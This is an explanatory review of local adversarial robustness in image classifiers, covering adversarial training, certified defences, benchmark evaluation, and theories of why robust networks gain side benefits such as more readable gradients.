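# Does Making Neural Networks Locally Robust Improve Their Other Properties?

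## What is local robustness, and what would count as a side benefit?

A neural network is locally robust at an input if small changes to that input don't affect the output. Most research on local robustness concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers first studied it as a security problem, because ordinary classifiers turned out to lack it at almost every input, and engineers have since found ways to train for it. Since 2018, researchers have also reported that networks trained to be robust differ from ordinary ones in ways nobody trained for, such as having gradients that are easier for people to read or features that carry over better to new tasks.

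An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

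The shifts are tiny but not random. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel in its harmful direction at once, a one-step attack they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They explained its success mostly with arithmetic. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n inputs, with weights of average size m. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so it takes very strong random noise to change most networks' labels, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

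### The definition and the budget

In the formal version that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give, a classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

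Robustness in the ℓ∞ norm does not guarantee robustness in the ℓ2 norm, or vice versa, because the two norms allow different changes to an image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every number to change by about 3% of its range. Changing them all by that much gives a change with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget allows a single number to change by half its range if the others stay the same.

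Those two CIFAR-10 budgets and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet are customary, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted them for their benchmark in *RobustBench* (2021). A change within the budget is supposed to leave what the picture shows unchanged. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether these budgets are realistic and argues that attacks at 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Some studies use other budgets, so two papers about "robust models" may concern networks that are robust to quite different degrees.

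The definition requires a network's answers to be stable but not correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every change within the budget. With a budget of zero, this is clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered images.

### How training makes a network robust

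The standard method is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack.

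In their CIFAR-10 experiments, pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8. The procedure takes a batch of training images and moves each to a random point within its budget. Then, seven times, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value more than 8 from the original back to the limit. This loop is called projected gradient descent (PGD). An ordinary training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels. For the next batch, the attack starts again with the new weights.

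Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect training on worst-case inputs to work, because it implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and the attack only approximates the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. When they trained against one-step FGSM attacks with a large perturbation budget, however, the network became robust to those attacks but not to PGD. Networks that were too small ended up predicting a single class for every image.

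Adversarial training gives no proof that the network is robust, but several other methods do. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the label that an existing classifier predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this method and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, though the guarantee holds only with high probability because it relies on sampling. Certified training computes bounds on the outputs that any allowed change to the input could produce, and trains the network until the correct label scores highest even in the worst case within those bounds. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no layer can increase that distance, neither can the whole network,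 and the label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. Such networks were small for years, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have scaled them to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet.

### How researchers measure it

Computing robust accuracy exactly would mean ruling out every adversarial example within the budget, which is intractable for networks of a useful size, so researchers compute bounds instead. A successful attack on an image shows that the network is not robust there, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. The share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier either proves robustness at an input, finds a counterexample or runs out of time (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026, *Faster Verified Explanations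 for Neural Networks*). The share of images that are correctly classified and proven robust is a lower bound. For one network produced by certified training, the lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound is 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For most networks trained without certification in mind, the lower bound is far too low to be informative, so papers typically report the upper bound.

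Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 87.3% of clean images correctly. The same network scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Running PGD for more steps does not always help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its labels. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks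 in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

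RobustBench grew out of this work. It is a public leaderboard that scores every entry with AutoAttack at a fixed budget, adds results from known stronger attacks, and excludes designs that merely make attacks hard to run. To qualify, a network must have usable gradients, give the same output each time and run no optimization loop when it makes a prediction. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 99 entries. The best has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the standard model at the bottom has 94.78% and 0.0%. Several published defences rank just above the standard model, with robust accuracy below 2%. Another entry, originally reported to have 52.4% robust accuracy, fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and then to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. Anyone who had used that network as an example of a robust model would have based their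 conclusions about robustness on a network that had very little.

RobustBench also provides a pool of models, more than 80 by 2021, that anyone can download with two lines of code. As a result, much of the research on side benefits now takes few resources.

### Where the idea of side benefits came from

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that adversarial training had made their network's weights "significantly more localized and interpretable", but they didn't pursue it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) popularized the idea that robustness has side benefits. Most of that paper is about how robust models tend to lose clean accuracy, a loss it proves is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The rest reports what it calls "unexpected benefits". Robust models' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the image, while standard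 models' gradients looked like noise. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked a robust model with much larger perturbations than those used in training, the altered image often came to resemble the wrong class. They described these experiments as exploratory.

Others soon extended the list. The RobustBench website justifies continued interest in the subject by citing work on transfer learning, interpretability, generalization, robustness to kinds of change not seen in training, and more stable training of image generators. Researchers have also linked robustness to better calibration, safer behaviour on unfamiliar data, less reliance on spurious features, and closer resemblance to human and animal vision. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, though sympathetic, wrote that the interpretability benefit still had to be confirmed. They also observed that much research already relied on it.

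### What would count

A robust network may have an attractive property for reasons other than its robustness. The most direct way to check is to compare a robust and a standard model with the same architecture and the same data, so that only the training method differs. Tsipras and colleagues compared their models this way.

The alternative is to take a pool of models and check whether the property rises with robust accuracy. This covers many more networks, but robust accuracy tends to vary with other things. The RobustBench table includes three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, each trained with 100 million extra synthetic images. As the network gets larger, robust accuracy rises from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%, and clean accuracy also rises, from 87.35% to 88.74%. Anything that improves with size or clean accuracy will correlate with robustness across such a pool,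 even if robustness contributes nothing. Croce and colleagues report that more robust CIFAR-10 models also do better on shifted versions of the data, but they concede that clean accuracy often rises at the same time.

Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy, which complicates comparisons between matched pairs of robust and standard models. Suppose a standard model scores 95% on clean pictures and 80% on blurred ones, while a robust model scores 87% and 77%. The robust model loses 10 points to blur and the standard one loses 15, so the robust model is sturdier by that measure, but it gets more of the blurred pictures wrong. Similarly, a network that is less confident in all its predictions will be less overconfident, but it may have become underconfident. A convincing measure has to separate the property being studied from these effects, for example by comparing models with equal clean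 accuracy.

Adversarial training also exposes a network to many altered images, which might have effects apart from robustness. Training on random noise is a useful control. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random pixel shifts instead of adversarial ones, and FGSM still fooled them on 86% to 90% of images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% after adversarial training. If a network trained on noise shows the same supposed benefit, robustness is probably not the cause. The opposite test is to make a network robust without any attack during training, using smoothing or Lipschitz bounds. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) applies that test to readable gradients.

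Finally, a benefit should recur with other architectures, norms and datasets. One of the earliest recorded benefits, a gain in accuracy on clean images, did not. In the same digit experiments, adversarial training cut the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Tsipras and colleagues later varied the dataset and the number of training images, and found the gain mainly on digits and mainly when training data were scarce. With the full training sets, the robust models had lower clean accuracy than the standard ones.

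## Why might robustness bring other benefits?

Adversarial training is designed only to keep a network's answers correct under small changes to the input. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it might improve other properties. It may make the network stop using cues that people can't see, make its output change more slowly as the input changes, or remove small impurities from its weights. An older theory connects stability near the training examples with accuracy on new ones. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can help tell them apart.

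### Robust and non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any function that maps an input to a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task to show how an accurate classifier can come to depend on features that an attacker can flip. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

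If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average rather than the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, they can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack leaves the strong feature close to +1 or −1, so its sign still matches the label 95% of the time.

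A cleverer classifier can't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard error of δ (its error rate on unaltered inputs) satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

An attacked input whose strong feature is right has weak features that point to the wrong class, so it looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the attacked input right must therefore get the clean one wrong. These clean inputs make up a share 1 − p of the clean data, and their attacked counterparts make up a share p of the attacked data, so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked data.

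In this task, adversarial training moves the classifier from the weak features to the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues argue that something similar happens with images. Small pixel changes don't affect what people see, so a network that is insensitive to them should learn features closer to the ones people use. If so, robust networks should have more readable gradients and more widely useful features, but lose clean accuracy wherever the dropped features were predictive. The remaining features may still be spurious. For example, a blue background is easy to see and survives small perturbations, but it is a spurious cue for recognising aeroplanes.

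This explanation only works if real datasets contain predictive features that small perturbations can flip. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to show that they do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature f useful if its average agreement with the label, E[y·f(x)], is positive, and robustly useful if that agreement stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

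Their main experiment trains a network on pictures that look mislabelled. They take a training image, such as a photo of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "frog". They perturb the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a frog, then label it "frog", though a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they train a new network on the result and test it on unaltered images with the correct labels. They choose each target class at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they base it on the original class, so that every dog image has the target "frog".

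| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more striking because the visible content of those training images is misleading. A network that learned from it would label real dogs "frog" and score close to zero. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

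Critics have questioned what the new network learns from, since the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the random-target accuracy comes from robust features. With fixed targets it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the new network's accuracy in that case.

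Alternatively, the labels themselves may carry information, since a trained network determined the label for each perturbed image. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network for two epochs, kept the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and gave them its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace sees both this experiment and the one with perturbed images as an indirect form of distillation, in which one network copies another. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their hypothesis predicts this copying of useful features.

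They also pointed to a case where such copying fails. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks to fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starts, still gave the right answer. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD attacks fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. In the fixed-target experiment, training on Nakkiran's attacks gave a test accuracy of 2.5%, against 23.7% for PGD at the same budget. So labels from a trained network aren't enough for a new one to learn the real classes. But Nakkiran's result also means that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network and contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed otherwise.

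Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are. They trained four extra copies of a network and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average prediction. Against a standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks barely affected the copies, which suggests that these attacks exploited quirks. At 8/255, the customary budget, the share was 0.2%, so ordinary attacks of that size on standard networks mostly manipulate features that other networks share.

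It's less clear that non-robust features are broadly useful. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" dataset by altering unrelated pictures until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to the original training images. Doing the same with a standard network gave a "non-robust" dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on both kinds of data, using ordinary supervised training and three methods that learn without labels. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust data and 0.307 for the non-robust data. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are mostly shortcuts for supervised classification. This conflicts with the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, but it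 supports the idea that a network loses little of general value by dropping these features.

The two kinds of feature may not be cleanly separate, however. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Ordinary training on the robust dataset also gives only some robustness, and only at small perturbation budgets. At 3/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% robust accuracy, against 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, training on the robust dataset gives 2.0%, while adversarial training on the original images gives 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the robust dataset had gone back to using non-robust features. Adversarial training must therefore do something during learning that a filtered dataset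 can't replace.

### Smoothness

A network's output may also change more slowly after robust training, whichever features it uses. For a network with two classes, let m(x) be the score for one class minus the score for the other, so that the sign of m gives the label. Suppose that near an image x the slope of m is at most s:

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ s · ‖x′ − x‖.

If a two-class network chooses the first class when m(x) is positive and the second when it is negative, and the slope of m is at most s, the label can't change until the input has moved a distance of at least |m(x)|/s. The network's confidence in the first class is usually computed as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so m = 4 means 98.2% confidence. With a slope of at most 2, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 can lower m only to 3, and the confidence stays above 95%. With a slope of 20, the same perturbation could lower m to −6, leaving the network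 99.8% confident in the wrong class.

Adversarial training encourages small slopes because, for a small ℓ∞ budget ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x) + ε · (sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries).

Minimizing this amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients. But the definition of local robustness doesn't require small slopes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label and the robust accuracy unchanged, but it makes the slopes ten times as steep and raises the confidence. Local robustness depends on the slope relative to the size of m.

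A slope bound limits a gradient's length but not its direction. A short gradient can still look like noise, so smoothness alone doesn't explain why a gradient would be readable. Ilyas and colleagues partly explain the direction, using a task with two classes normally distributed around opposite means. Suppose the means are at ±1 on one coordinate, where the variance is 1, and at ±0.2 on another, where the variance is 0.01. The best standard classifier divides each mean by its variance, so it weights the second coordinate 20 times as heavily as the first, even though the classes are much farther apart on the first. Robust training acts roughly like adding variance to every coordinate. Adding 1 to both variances lowers the weight ratio from 20 to 0.4, and the gradient then points much more directly from one class to the other. Researchers studying off-manifold robustness ask a related question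 about real images, namely which directions a network becomes insensitive to.

The bound also limits confidence where classes lie close together. If two images of different classes are a distance of 3 apart and the slope is at most 2, their values of m can differ by at most 6. If the network labels both correctly, it can't be more than 95.3% confident about both. Smooth networks should therefore be less overconfident, at least near other classes. But a network can also be too smooth and end up underconfident, so smoothness doesn't guarantee that confidence matches accuracy.

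Nakkiran gives an example in which steepness causes vulnerability without any non-robust features in the data. The task is to tell nearly white images (pixel values near +1) from nearly black ones (near −1), and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorized 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. To fit a wrong label, the network has to change its answer sharply around that image, and after this training, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. After one epoch, before it had memorized the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

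Experiments on real images can also separate the two effects. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network on worst-case small changes to its weights instead of its inputs. Crawford and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and that far fewer of the successful attacks exploited quirks of the single network. But manipulating the network's features took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.38, the same as for a standard network, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. If a side benefit of robustness also appears with sharpness-aware minimization, non-robust features are probably not the reason. If smoothness is the reason, Lipschitz-bounded networks should have the benefit even without training on attacks. If they lacked it at similar slopes and accuracy, that would be strong evidence against the smoothness explanation.

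### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up features that the network already has. Their theory concerns artificial data of the form

x = Mz + noise,

where the d columns of the matrix M are the true features, all at right angles to each other. The vector z determines how much of each feature an input contains. Only about k of its d entries are nonzero, where k is much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, in which every feature counts about equally. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold.

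Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary gradient descent gives many of the neurons weights of roughly this form:

weights ≈ (one true feature) + (a small amount, of order k/d, of every other feature).

They call the second part a dense mixture. It forms because each training step moves the weights in a direction that agrees with the label on average, and the sum of all the true features (with the appropriate signs) is such a direction. The mixture doesn't come from superposition, because this setup has exactly as many features as dimensions.

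Suppose that d is 10,000 and k is 28. A clean input contains only about 28 features, so it barely overlaps with the mixture. Ignoring constants, a clean input of length 1 changes the neuron's total by about k/d, or 0.003. A perturbation of the same length that contains a little of every feature overlaps with the whole mixture and changes the total by about k/√d, or 0.28, a hundred times as much. Gradient descent on clean inputs therefore does almost nothing to remove the mixture, while an attacker can exploit it in many neurons at once. The same direction works against networks with different random starts, which would explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

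As d grows, the ordinarily trained network's clean error and robust accuracy both approach zero, even with unlimited training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li continue from those weights with adversarial training, robust accuracy rises to nearly 100% at perturbation sizes where it had been near zero, while the total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared size. They also prove that linear classifiers can't achieve this robustness, because such classifiers have no thresholds to cut off small signals. That may help explain why Mądry and colleagues needed larger networks for adversarial training.

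The theory predicts that a robust network's features will be cleaner versions of a standard network's, whereas the account based on non-robust features suggests that whole features disappear. To test this prediction, Allen-Zhu and Li took standard AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10 and trained them further on adversarial examples. The ResNet-34 networks went from 0% to more than 42% robust accuracy, while most neurons' weights kept pointing in nearly the same direction. If most had turned to new directions, purification would have been a poor description of adversarial training. In pictures of the neurons' preferred inputs, the noisy patterns became cleaner.

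These experiments start from a standard network, as the theorem does, whereas adversarial training usually starts from random weights. In that case, the theory implies that the mixtures never form. Allen-Zhu and Li call their work a provisional step because natural images have much richer structure than a sparse sum of features, and because the proof covers only two-layer networks. Their account is the most specific of these about what changes inside the network, but it also depends most on an artificial setting.

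### Algorithmic robustness

The oldest argument predates adversarial examples in deep learning. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, asked when a learning algorithm's loss on new examples stays close to its loss on the training set. They divide the space of all possible labelled examples into K cells, without looking at the training data. An algorithm is robust in their sense if, whenever a new example falls in the same cell as a training example, the losses on the two differ by at most some amount a. If the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, and the loss never exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − q

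|expected loss − training loss| ≤ a + B · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q)) / n).

The first term covers differences within a cell. The second covers the possibility that the training set has too many examples in some cells and too few in others, which is more of a problem when there are many cells.

Local robustness fits this framework easily. If a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance γ of each training input, cells no wider than γ make the first term zero. The number of cells is then the number of labels times the covering number, which is the number of small regions needed to cover the input space.

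With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image needs 32 intervals. That makes 32³⁰⁷² cells, a number with more than 4,600 digits. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 50,000 training images, that requires fewer than about 36,000 cells.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, improved the result by replacing K with the number of cells that the training examples occupy, multiplied by a term that grows with the logarithm of K. They report that in many real datasets, the occupied cells are a tiny share of the total. This is a large improvement, but the bound is still too loose to be useful in the CIFAR-10 example. The logarithm of 32³⁰⁷² is about 10,600, and with 50,000 images the new bound exceeds 1 even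 if every image falls in a single cell. Larger cells would lower the bound, but robustness at 8/255 doesn't guarantee similar losses within them.

Even where the bound is informative, it limits only the gap between training and test loss. A robust network can have a small gap and still have higher training and test loss than a standard network, so the drop in clean accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues found doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem may still have little relevance to real networks. Xu and Mannor also proved that any algorithm that generalizes must have a weaker form of robustness, as they define it. Standard networks generalize well with almost no local robustness, so the stability that generalization requires can't be the property that adversarial training adds.

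### Inputs outside the ball

None of these arguments guarantees anything about inputs far from the data. If a network is robust at every training and test image, replacing its predictions with random labels everywhere outside the small balls around those images would leave its clean and robust accuracy unchanged. Yet ordinary changes to an image lead outside these balls. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.1 to every pixel value is a change with Euclidean length 5.5, which is eleven times the usual ℓ2 budget. It is also more than three times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

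Real training doesn't produce random labels outside the balls, so robustness may still have effects there. A network that has stopped using a non-robust feature, or has lost its dense mixtures, will probably treat distant images differently too, since it applies the same weights to every input. A slope bound applies outside the balls only if it holds across the whole input space, as it does for Lipschitz-bounded networks, and even then the guarantee weakens with distance. Algorithmic robustness is the least useful here, because its bound assumes that new examples come from the training distribution.

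## Do robust networks have gradients that people can read?

An input gradient measures, for each pixel in an image, how much a network's output would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Attackers use the gradient of the loss, but researchers who want to explain a prediction usually take the gradient of the predicted class's score. They turn it into a saliency map, a picture in which pixels with larger gradients are brighter. If the network labels a photo "dog" and the bright pixels cover the dog, the map suggests that the label depended on the dog and not on the grass behind it.

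Standard networks' saliency maps mostly look like static, even when the networks are accurate. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because its loss depends on the network's outputs at the training images and not on the gradients there. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training does constrain the gradients, because they help determine the loss at the worst nearby input.

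Researchers call the clearer gradients that Tsipras and colleagues saw in robust models "perceptually aligned". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term has covered several findings. It can mean that a saliency map highlights the relevant parts of an image, or that following the gradient for many steps turns the image into a recognisable example of another class.

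### Making pictures with a classifier

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used robust classifiers to generate images. The method fits a normal distribution to the training images of each class and draws a random starting image from it. It then runs PGD in reverse, changing the pixels step by step to lower the loss for the chosen class. This produced recognisable animals and objects, whereas the same procedure with a standard network only makes an image grainier.

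On ImageNet, the generated pictures got an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photos. But this score is higher when a separate network classifies the images confidently, and images optimized against one classifier are often classified confidently by others too. Santurkar and colleagues give this as a likely reason for their high score. BigGAN did far better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (7.4 against 36.0, where lower is better). The robust classifier was also only 45% accurate. Its gradients clearly contained a lot of visible information about the classes, but it wasn't a state-of-the-art image generator.

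The same method can fill in missing parts of a photo or turn a horse into a zebra, but it depends on what the classifier has learned. The method had problems with ℓ∞-robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that on such easy tasks a network may rely on backgrounds instead of the animals.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated these experiments with randomized smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos with added Gaussian noise, but not on adversarial examples. At each step, they estimated the smoothed classifier's gradient by averaging the network's gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images resembled the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, but often lacked overall coherence. A generated solar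 dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With more smoothing noise, which makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, the images tended to show a single object instead of scattered parts.

Networks can therefore have readable gradients without being trained on adversarial images. Averaging may explain part of the effect, though. SmoothGrad, a saliency-map method, also averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an image, and it produces sharper maps for ordinary networks.

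Researchers have since put aligned gradients to practical use. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that an image generator makes better pictures when a robust classifier guides it than when a standard one does. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter its label.

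### Why the gradients look like images

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often model that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving a photo slightly along the surface gives another plausible photo, perhaps with slightly different lighting, while moving it off the surface adds something that real photos don't contain, such as faint static.

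Suppose CIFAR-10 images can vary in 100 independent directions along the manifold, out of 3,072 in total. A gradient in a random direction would then have about 97% of its squared length off the manifold, so it would look like noise.

Srinivas and colleagues explain aligned gradients by off-manifold robustness, which means that a network's output changes less when noise pushes an image off the manifold than when noise moves it along the manifold. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. A small change u alters the output by about g · u, where g is the gradient. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change is therefore σ²‖g‖². If g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold, the off-manifold part of the noise causes an average squared change of σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one by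 the other gives

off-manifold sensitivity / total sensitivity = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

The theorem is close to a restatement, so the explanation depends on whether robust training lowers this ratio. This isn't obvious, because the usual training methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it should, using the case where training penalizes the squared length of the gradient. Images of different classes differ along the manifold, so a network needs some slope in those directions to tell them apart, but it needs none off the manifold, where there are no training images. A mild penalty should therefore remove mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient, while a heavy penalty should also shrink the useful part and reduce accuracy.

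To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As they strengthened the training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Eventually on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

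They also measured how readable a gradient is by comparing it with the score of the data distribution, which is the gradient of the log probability of an image given its class. (This "score" is unrelated to the scores that a classifier gives to classes.) The data distribution's score points towards more probable images, and a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, provides an estimate of it. They measured the similarity between the two gradients with LPIPS, which compares the network AlexNet's responses to two pictures and agrees well with people's judgements of similarity.

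With all three training methods, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On ImageNet photos shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, excessively robust models also had less aligned gradients and lower accuracy. So the more robust of two networks could have more or less readable gradients, depending on which side of the peak they are on.

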